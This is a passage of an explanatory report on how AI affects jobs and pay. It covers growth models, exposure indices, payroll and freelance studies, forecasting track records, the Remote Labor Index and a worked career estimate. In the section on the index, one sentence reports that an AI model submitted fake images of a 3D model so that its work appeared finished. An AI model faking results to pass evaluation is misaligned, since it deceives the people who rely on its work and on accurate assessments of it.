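All these reasons for optimism assume that machines can't do some essential task. Autor's slides compare an economy of that kind with the one in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed*, where computing power can replace people at everything. Write Q for computing power, L for labour, and α for the weight of the tasks that only people can do. With a bottleneck, output is

Y = Q^(1 − α) × L^α

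and the wage is α × Y/L, which rises as fast as output. Without one, output is

Y = A × (Q + κL)

where A is the productivity of computing power and κ is the amount needed to replace one worker. The wage is then A × κ, however large Q becomes. Take α = 0.5 and set L, A and κ to 1:

| Computing power | Output with a bottleneck | Wage with a bottleneck | Output without one | Wage without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
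| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 65 | 1 |

Autor asks whether anyone would miss us if we all stayed at home. In the last row, output would then fall from 8 to zero in the economy with a bottleneck, but only from 65 to 64 in the economy without one. The economy without a bottleneck is much richer, but workers receive less than 2% of its income, compared with 50% in the economy with one.

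Pay can also fall before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, calculate how wages change as machines become able to do more tasks. In their example with abundant capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, starting when machines can do around 83%. At first, people concentrate on the remaining tasks and are scarce there. Eventually there are more than enough people for those tasks, and some have to compete directly with machines at the others. A bottleneck therefore protects pay only while the people who can work on it are scarce. This is the crowding that Garicano and colleagues warn of, but across a whole economy.

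Whether the tasks left to people become more valuable depends on how much capital there is and how many tasks can never be automated. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose 2025 work Autor summarises, assume that some tasks will always need people and that plentiful output from other tasks can't replace those tasks. Labour's share of income then rises towards 100%, but the economy grows only as fast as people improve at them, about 0.5% a year. By the same logic, even infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%, because software is about 2% of the American economy.

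Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, get opposite results from one model by changing one assumption at a time. If computing power is scarce compared with the work worth doing, everyone keeps a job, including people who know less than the AI. If it is abundant, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. But if AI can't imitate one kind of human ability, everyone specialises in supplying that ability, nobody is unemployed, and workers receive all the gains from AI.

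### What would tell the models apart

The models disagree less about economics than about facts that researchers could check:

| Model | What it assumes | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gans and Goldfarb | Every task is essential, and freed time improves the others | People do the remaining tasks measurably better after automation |
| Garicano and colleagues | The cost of dividing a job decides who does what | Pay falls where firms split jobs, and holds where they can't |
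| Autor and Thompson | Pay follows the expertise that the remaining tasks require | Pay rises and fewer people qualify, or the reverse |
| Gans | Pay follows a job's most expert task, and handovers cost time | Junior vacancies disappear while senior jobs grow broader |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines take over a growing share of all tasks | Pay rises until few tasks are left, then drops sharply |
| Restrepo | Computing power can eventually do all essential work | Pay stops rising with output once machines can do the last task |

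Payroll data alone won't settle whether the tasks left to people become more valuable. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for most of the transition, just as in the O-ring model, so a decade of good pay is no evidence that a bottleneck will last. Gans wants researchers to record how workers spend their time before and after a firm adopts AI, how good the remaining work is, and whether employers create new specialist jobs. He also notes that pay records don't capture changes in how hard people work.

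The best evidence would come from workplaces where machines have just become able to do the last task left to people. If employers there keep people on and pay them more, something other than AI's limits is protecting them, such as the law or customers' preferences. Breast screening could be an early case, since programmes can compare the cancers found and missed, and radiologists' pay, before and after AI starts to read mammograms alone.

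## What do hiring, pay and employment show so far?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have nearly four years of records in which to look for AI's effects on jobs. Most rank occupations by their exposure to AI, then check whether the more exposed ones have done worse, so their findings depend partly on the ranking.

### Which jobs count as exposed

Eloundou and colleagues score a task 1 if a language model alone can halve the time it takes, 0.5 if halving the time requires extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. A job's exposure is the average of its task scores, so a job with four tasks scoring 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would have an exposure of 0.5. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports average exposures for broad groups of occupations, ranging from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computing and mathematics.

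These scores rate what a model could do. The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people use AI for by matching conversations with Claude to the same government list of tasks. Two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combined the two approaches in 2026. They counted a task as covered only if a model could speed it up and people were using Claude for it at work. *Labor market impacts*, a summary of their results, reports that 33% of tasks in computing and mathematics were covered, although a model could speed up 94% of them. Programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and mechanics, had no coverage.

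Ratings and observed use are loosely related. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 across 756 occupations, so the ratings account for about 41% of the variation in use.

The exposure measures are hardest to reconcile for the creative and analytic jobs that matter here. Eloundou and colleagues put writers among the most exposed workers, but graphic designers were one of the five occupations whose scores changed most with the rating method. Anthropic's records of Claude use are no more reliable for designers, because Claude was not an image generator like Midjourney when Anthropic collected them. Market research analysts and financial analysts are highly exposed on both measures. But when its AI raters had to consult current evidence about what AI can do, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) found much lower exposure for information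 security analysts and software testers than Eloundou and colleagues did.

Observed AI use may predict near-term job growth better than ratings of what AI could do. For each 10 points of extra observed coverage, the US government's forecast of an occupation's growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower, while the ratings have no such relationship with the forecasts. But these are forecasts, not actual job growth, and the forecasters may have been looking at the same news about AI.

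### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, a company that pays staff on behalf of other firms. Its August 2026 update covers between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025.

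Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%. Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from other jobs, whereas mass layoffs would have raised them. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and unexposed jobs, though the records don't include bonuses, commissions or shares.

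The study also comes closer than most to testing whether AI complements people. Anthropic sorts Claude conversations by whether Claude does the task for the user or helps the user do it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the first kind of use was one standard deviation higher. The second kind had no clear link to employment growth among young workers, and was linked to growth about 2 points higher among people aged 41 to 49. This is weak evidence about any particular skill, because a programmer who gets help from Claude may also need fewer colleagues.

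The main finding shrinks a good deal when the economists allow for other differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth:

| Allowing for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
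| All three | 8 |

The last gap could be due to chance. It is unclear whether adjusting for degrees makes the estimate more accurate. If AI is best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the job market for graduates was weakening for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

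The decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Their employment in these jobs boomed during the pandemic, but the relative gain of 13 points had already disappeared by November 2022. Their relative employment then fell to about 17 points below its earlier level, which is hard to explain as the end of a boom. The sample may also exaggerate the change. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in a large national survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs and don't claim that AI caused them.

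### Comparing users with non-users

Exposure scores don't show which firms use AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, lawyers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024 the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2% in either direction. This was also true of people who used chatbots daily or reported large time savings.

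Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere. This counts against AI as the cause, though about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is only between more and less AI use. A firm might also stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to do their work.

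A 2025 American study by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found the opposite. It used the career histories of about 62 million workers and counted firms as AI adopters if they had advertised for people to introduce generative AI. Junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, mostly because hiring slowed, while senior employment kept rising. Firms that advertise for such specialists are probably unusual in other ways, and most firms can start using a chatbot without hiring a specialist.

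Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied US firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They used CVs to identify what each firm's AI specialists had built, then measured how closely those systems matched the tasks in each job. A firm's prospects can influence whether it adopts AI, so the economists used a difference between firms that had little to do with their prospects. Some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for them to adopt.

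When a job's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. When the same average exposure was more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. For example, software that files expense reports frees time for other work, but a chatbot that answers every kind of customer query leaves the worker little else to do. This is some of the best evidence that people can gain from the tasks AI leaves them, though it concerns employment and an older kind of AI. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which more than made up for the remaining losses in the best-paid exposed jobs.

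### The newest results

Several releases in the second half of 2026 seem to contradict one another:

- In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively was no different from employment at other firms.
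- In the United States, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, either against earlier summers or against older graduates. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.
- The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear link between AI use and employment in its October analysis, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. A year earlier, the Lab had found that the shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs had barely moved in 33 months, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.
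- Unemployment claims did rise among some highly exposed workers, namely those who were highly educated or who worked in technology or in San Francisco. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* adds that other economic changes could explain this.

Most of these results are compatible. In the payroll data, exposed occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022. Employment in those occupations fell 11%, which took about 6 points off the age group's total, while 10% growth in other occupations added about 4, so the total fell by only about 2%. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, and someone who never got a first job does not count as having lost one. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) makes a similar point about the whole American economy, where AI may be slowing hiring more than it raises unemployment.

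Studies still reach different conclusions about the cause, mainly because some compare occupations and others compare employers. If AI were behind the fall in junior hiring, we would expect the fall to be clearest where people use AI most. That pattern appears in the American firm data but not in the Danish data. On balance, the evidence suggests a real decline in entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI, to which AI may have contributed. It doesn't show widespread job losses so far.

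### What job adverts show about skills

Occupations are a poor guide to skills, so researchers have also counted the skills that employers name in job adverts. Elina Mäkelä and Fabian Stephany analysed 12 million US vacancies from 2018 to 2023. As AI jobs spread, demand rose for teamwork, digital literacy and resilience, and fell for customer service and text review. Andrew Green's 2024 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was less reassuring. In occupations highly exposed to AI, the share of adverts asking for at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill rose by 8 percentage points. But when Green compared individual workplaces, demand for these skills had started to fall at the most exposed ones.

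Both studies mostly describe the years before generative AI, and newer studies are weaker. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that mentions of AI and "soft" skills rose and mentions of routine work fell in about 157,000 job adverts from 2018 to 2025. The adverts come from 13 sources that cover different places and jobs. One source contains general American vacancies from 2019 and another contains business analysts' jobs from 2024, so analytic skills could become more common in the collection even if no employer changed its requirements.

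Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, collected job adverts in ten countries up to May 2026 and found that about three quarters to four fifths of AI-related vacancies were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. But they searched for adverts using AI keywords, which would miss a hospital that wanted staff who listen better because software now writes its notes. Advert studies also rarely count creativity or judgment separately, so we know little about whether demand for either has changed.

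Even a perfect count of adverts would be weak evidence that a skill is scarce or well paid. Suppose 400 of 1,000 adverts ask for good judgment one year, and 300 of 600 ask for it the next. The share has risen from 40% to 50%, but 100 fewer adverts ask for it. Most employers would also like staff who communicate well, and they may list that skill without testing for it or paying extra. To show that a skill is scarce, a study would need to find that people who have more of it earn more than otherwise similar colleagues.

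Demand for AI skills is a partial test of which skills complement AI. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, asked 1,725 people with hiring experience to choose between pairs of invented CVs. Mentioning AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The increase was smaller for graphic designers, whose recruiters were more worried about AI's effect on creative work. Certificates usually added little beyond the candidate's own claim to have the skills.

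This is good evidence that recruiters respond to the words, but weaker evidence that they value the ability, since they could not see whether a candidate had it. Earlier work that Stephany and colleagues cite found that adverts asking for AI skills also offer about 20% more pay. However, firms that want such skills tend to pay better anyway.

### What investors expect

Share prices reflect expectations about the future, so they might show effects of AI that have not yet reached wages. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to build a weekly index of growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. They then measured how closely each company's share price moved with the index.

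To link companies to skills, the economists gave each occupation the average exposure of the industries that employ it, then compared occupations with different skill requirements. Occupations one standard deviation higher in nonroutine interactive work, such as persuading and instructing, had market exposure 0.16 standard deviations higher. For nonroutine analytic work, exposure was 0.17 standard deviations lower. The largest figure was 0.26, for skill in interaction and communication. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane had grouped analysis and interaction together and expected computers to complement both. Investors now seem to expect AI to complement interactive work but not analytic work.

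This is not a forecast of pay. A call-centre company's shares might rise with AI use because investors expect it to replace its staff, and its workers' interactive skills would then score highly even though their jobs were at risk. The method also can't separate a skill from the industries that use it. Exposure was most positive in retail and among the most negative in health, although sales assistants and nurses both work with people. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use and probably overrepresents software developers. Borri and colleagues also found that earlier exposure measures explain less than 2% of the variation in theirs, which is another reason not to rely on any single ranking.

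### Freelancers

Freelance markets should show AI's effects early, since clients buy one task at a time and can stop buying it tomorrow. In Garicano's terms, these jobs are weak bundles. Two studies of large online platforms compared exposed work with less exposed work before and after the new tools appeared:

| Freelance work | What fell | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | New adverts | 30% |
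| Software and web development | New adverts | 21% |
| Graphic design and 3D modelling | New adverts | 17% |
| Writing and editing | Freelancers' monthly earnings | 5% |
| Design and image editing | Freelancers' monthly earnings | 9% |

The figures for adverts come from Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, and those for earnings from Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou. Earnings may have fallen less than adverts because established freelancers kept their regular clients, but the studies also used different platforms and comparison groups. Both cover the first months after the tools' release, long before AI agents could finish a freelance project on their own, so the effect is probably larger now.

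Translators have had longer to adjust. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that, without machine translation, the United States would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. In a survey of nearly 800 members of Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to reply.

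The evidence on programmers is mixed. Adverts for software work fell in Demirci and colleagues' data, but Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong found that freelance web developers gained work and income after ChatGPT's release, while translators lost both. The results for programmers may differ partly because "programming" covers several skills. Ole Teutloff and colleagues divided adverts on one platform into 116 types of work and found that demand for writing and translation fell 20% to 50% below trend, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%. The fall was largest for short projects. Demand for novices generally fell even in the kinds of work that AI complemented.

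### Do weaker or stronger workers gain more?

Within a single task, AI usually narrows the gap between less and more skilled workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents given an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled resolved about 30% more, while the best worked slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, on tasks that suited the AI, those who began below average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%.

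Narrower performance gaps don't guarantee better prospects for weaker workers. If a novice with AI gets nearly as much done as a veteran, employers could hire more novices, or they could give the AI to their current veterans and hire nobody. The payroll data look more like the second case. Novices also gain most on problems the AI can already solve, where employers are most likely to try doing without them.

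Hui and colleagues found no sign that a good record protected freelancers, and some evidence that the best freelancers lost the most. AI may have made them harder to recognise. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on a freelance site, where a tailored letter used to be a sign of a capable and interested worker. Once anyone could produce one in seconds, the letters were of little use for judging applicants. In their simulation of a market without this signal, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

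Who gains also depends on which of a worker's skills AI replaces. Freund and Mann estimated American workers' skills from their pay and career moves, then projected what would happen if language models took over information processing. In their projection, people who excelled at that work left office jobs and lost pay. Office workers who were better with customers or at coordinating colleagues gained, and people who moved into office work after AI took over the part they had been bad at gained the most.

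This is a projection, but the Danish records show a similar pattern. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, often into clerical work or IT support. The earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. However, there were too few of them to affect the average, and people often change jobs for better pay anyway.

### From capability to pay

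The AI systems of late 2026 will take time to affect wages, because employers have to adopt a system, reorganise work around it and then renegotiate pay. In Denmark, most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots by the end of 2024. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted them had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work. None of this had changed their earnings, although most of them negotiate pay every year.

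Average pay can also rise when hiring slows, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a firm employs ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000, and five juniors leave without being replaced. Average pay rises from $75,000 to about $83,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new recruits. Pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, but young recruits' starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure.

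A larger gap in the evidence is that payroll records contain job titles and salaries, but no measure of how creative or perceptive anyone is. If employers have begun to pay more for good judgment within an occupation, these records would not show it. Deming could estimate how much social skills raise earnings because his surveys had assessed people when they were young and later recorded what they earned between the ages of 25 and 33. The same earnings data for people who were 22 when ChatGPT appeared could not be complete before 2033.

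## How well can anyone predict which skills will last?

Someone choosing a career now can't wait until the 2030s for earnings data, so she has to rely on forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how fast employers and customers will respond. Forecasters have recently predicted AI's economic effects rather well but its abilities badly.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, against events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

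| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

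Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, but he still didn't expect 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. He gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also didn't appreciate that progress tends to multiply low scores, so going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

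Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Many of the misses in Todd's review may therefore come from one surprise, the speed-up after 2024, so they don't prove that the next forecasts will also be too low.

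However, forecasters still underestimated the pace of AI progress in spring 2026, although they had known about the speed-up for some time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April. It asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time an expert would need, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, testers measured a new model at 3.1 hours.

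Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They were right.

### When would machines write, compose and prove theorems?

Surveys of AI researchers provide longer forecasts for particular skills. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 researchers in 2016 about a list of milestones. The table shows the year by which the researchers as a group gave AI an even chance of reaching each one:

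| Milestone | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots missed the date |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Robots missed the date |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | In 2025 an AI-made track led a US chart of country downloads, which is much easier to top |
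| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | No clear case yet |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 in 2025 |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | AI proved such theorems in 2026, but people mostly chose them |

The researchers expected AI to manage the physical tasks first and the mathematics last, but it has reached the milestones in nearly the opposite order. Shifting all of their 2016 forecasts earlier would not have fixed the errors, because the laundry forecast would have been even further off.

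Later surveys were barely better at predicting progress in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, who expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years and solve a famous open problem in 27. A year later, a survey of 1,580 researchers (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*) gave a median date of about 2054 for a famous problem, according to Todd. Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. He had given this sort of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In June 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) accurately reported that the best model had solved six or seven of the ten problems in First Proof's second round, but that result was a poor guide to the next six months.

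Researchers' forecasts also depend partly on how the question is worded, and so does any career plan based on one of their dates. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116. The gap is puzzling because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it. Respondents who chose the year for a given probability expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years, while those who chose the probability for a given year expected it in 34.

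The 2023 survey also asked which occupations would be among the last that machines could fully take over. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which are now among the most exposed to AI. These researchers mostly work in computing themselves, and people probably see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's work.

### Real freelance projects

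Exams and contests are a poor measure of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a better one, based on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, games and data analysis. They took people a median of 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200 and the average $633.

For each project, the freelancer supplied the written brief, the files needed and the finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. If most of them think it is at least as good as the freelancer's, the project counts as automated. The index is the percentage of projects automated.

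When the index launched in October 2025, Manus scored highest of the six agents tested, at 2.5%. About 46% of the agents' work was poor, 36% was incomplete and 18% included corrupted or unusable files. The few successes were mostly in creative work such as sound effects, logos and advertisements, which does not support the idea that AI would master creative work last.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article on the July 2026 update, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, up from a record of 4.17% before that round. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new model that scored 41.3%.

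We can use these figures to test Todd's point about multiplication. The top score rose 6.4-fold in roughly eight months, from October to July. Four more months of growth at that rate would multiply the score by the square root of 6.4, or about 2.5, taking it from 16.1% to 41%. Adding points at the old rate would have given only 23%. Multiplication worked well here, but another four months of it would take the score above 100%, so it must soon stop working. Three results from different set-ups are also weak evidence for any rule. In July, for example, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while its rivals had $50.

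### What the index leaves out

The index probably overstates how much freelance work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need contact with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that need a team, such as project management. They also excluded physical work and work whose results take time to appear, leaving 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. In every remaining project, someone had already worked out and written down what the client wanted, which many designers would say is the hard part.

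Counting projects also gives a $50 job the same weight as a $5,000 one. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these accounted for 1.2% of the total value.

A client whose agent succeeds 41% of the time still has to find out which results are good. According to 新智元, AI judges overrated the newer models by up to about three times. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model. People who can check work this way have a useful skill for as long as AI judges remain this poor.

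In other ways, the index may understate AI's effect on work. It measures only whether AI can finish a project alone, so a designer who uses AI to finish two projects a day instead of one would not affect the score.

### Reasons not to overcorrect

AI beat nearly every forecast, but there are good arguments against concluding that all office skills will soon lose their value.

Progress on tests may not carry over to messy work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI the regular tasks of their research organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They argue that ordinary tests overstate AI's abilities because test makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. In November,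 Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the one that scored 41.3% on the freelance projects, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Adoption also takes time. Three years after ChatGPT's release, people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks. Even impressive results can take years to affect jobs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discussed hundreds of mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October. He knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects some to become useful once people understand the ideas.

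Some well-known forecasts of automation were far too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failures were about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site has no named author and selects the most prominent predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts in general. But they match Todd's review, which found that people underestimated what AI could do and were right to expect little immediate effect on employment.

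### Four methods and how they fail

The oldest method is to ask experts what machines can't do. Experts can identify real obstacles, but their lists of safe skills from 2003 to 2023 proved unreliable, and the surveys of researchers were wrong by decades about mathematics. Engineers can also use a clear description of an obstacle to work out what to fix. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work. By July 2026 developers had added a second agent that checked the files against the brief and returned them with a list of problems.

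Extending trends has worked better recently, because it doesn't require anyone to understand why AI improves. But it needs a test with several years of results, and nobody has one for comforting a patient or settling a dispute between colleagues. Trends can also change speed, as happened after 2024.

A third method is to ask whether someone can easily check the results. If a program can mark the answers, developers can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and train it towards whatever worked. This explains why AI improved fastest at mathematics and programming. But AI also became good at prose and persuasion, which no program can mark, by learning from human writing and people's ratings. Conversely, anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt, but training is slow because each attempt takes a real robot and real time. Easy checking is therefore a good sign that AI will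 learn a skill quickly, but its absence is only weak evidence that the skill will last. Trends in AI performance are also misleading, because the skills that are easiest to test tend to be those on which AI improves fastest.

The fourth method is to ask what protects the skill: AI's limits, customers' preferences, the law or cost. Each protection can end for a different reason, so people using this method know what to watch. A better model removes the protection that comes from AI's limits, but a legal protection lasts until lawmakers waive it. A cost advantage over AI can disappear quickly. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every freelance project, it would have cost about $930 per accepted project, above the average human price of $633. At the November success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per accepted project. The method's main weakness is that people often misidentify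 the protection. Radiologists kept their jobs for a decade, and researchers still disagree about whether weak tools, insurance rules or rising demand did most to protect them. The method also doesn't predict when a protection will end.

### A worked estimate

These methods work best together. The fourth is for choosing which probabilities to estimate, and the others help to estimate them. For example, a freelance graphic designer is good at finding out what clients want and revising a design until they are happy. She wants to know the chance that most clients will still pay a person for this work.

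She needs two numbers for each date: the chance that AI can do this as well as a typical designer, and the chance that most clients will still use a person if it can. Assuming that clients stay with people for as long as AI falls short, the chance she wants is

(1 − chance that AI can do it) + (chance that AI can do it) × (chance that clients stay anyway)

| | 2028 | 2031 | 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
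| AI can do it as well as a typical designer | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| If so, most clients still use a person | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Most clients still use a person | 90% | 55% | 28% |

For 2031, for example, the sum is 25% + 75% × 40% = 55%. The inputs are guesses, but each has a reason. No test covers client contact in design, but AI already does well in typed persuasion and structured job interviews, so an even chance by 2028 seems fair. Slow adoption supports 80% for that year, but the figure isn't higher because freelance clients switch faster than most employers. By 2041 habit will matter less, and logo buyers care mainly about the quality of the design.

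The estimate for two years ahead is fairly robust. If the chance that AI can do the work by 2028 were 90% instead of 50%, the estimate would fall only from 90% to 82%.

The estimate for 2041 is much less certain. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all tasks in every office occupation. Assuming that happens, they gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a 24% chance by 2041. If the designer used 24% instead of 90%, her result would rise from 28% to 81%.

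She has reasons to prefer a higher figure than the panel's. AI can master one occupation long before it masters all of them, and matching a typical designer is easier than beating the best. The panel's record on near-term progress also suggests that its dates are too late. But the researchers who expected robots to fold laundry by 2022 were too early, so she should treat her figure for 2041 as a wide range, perhaps from 25% to 80%.

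Her figures cover only whether clients want a person, not how much they pay. If AI takes over the drawing, designers who used to draw will compete for the client work. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that this competition pushes fees below today's level. Then the chance that most clients still want a person in 2031 and pay at least today's fees is about 28%, half of the 55% in the table.

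She should write the figures down with the date and decide in advance what would change them. If AI handled whole commissions by the end of 2027, including the conversations with clients, the chance that AI can do the work would rise to 100%. Her figure for 2028 would then fall to 80%, and only clients' habits and preferences would still protect her.
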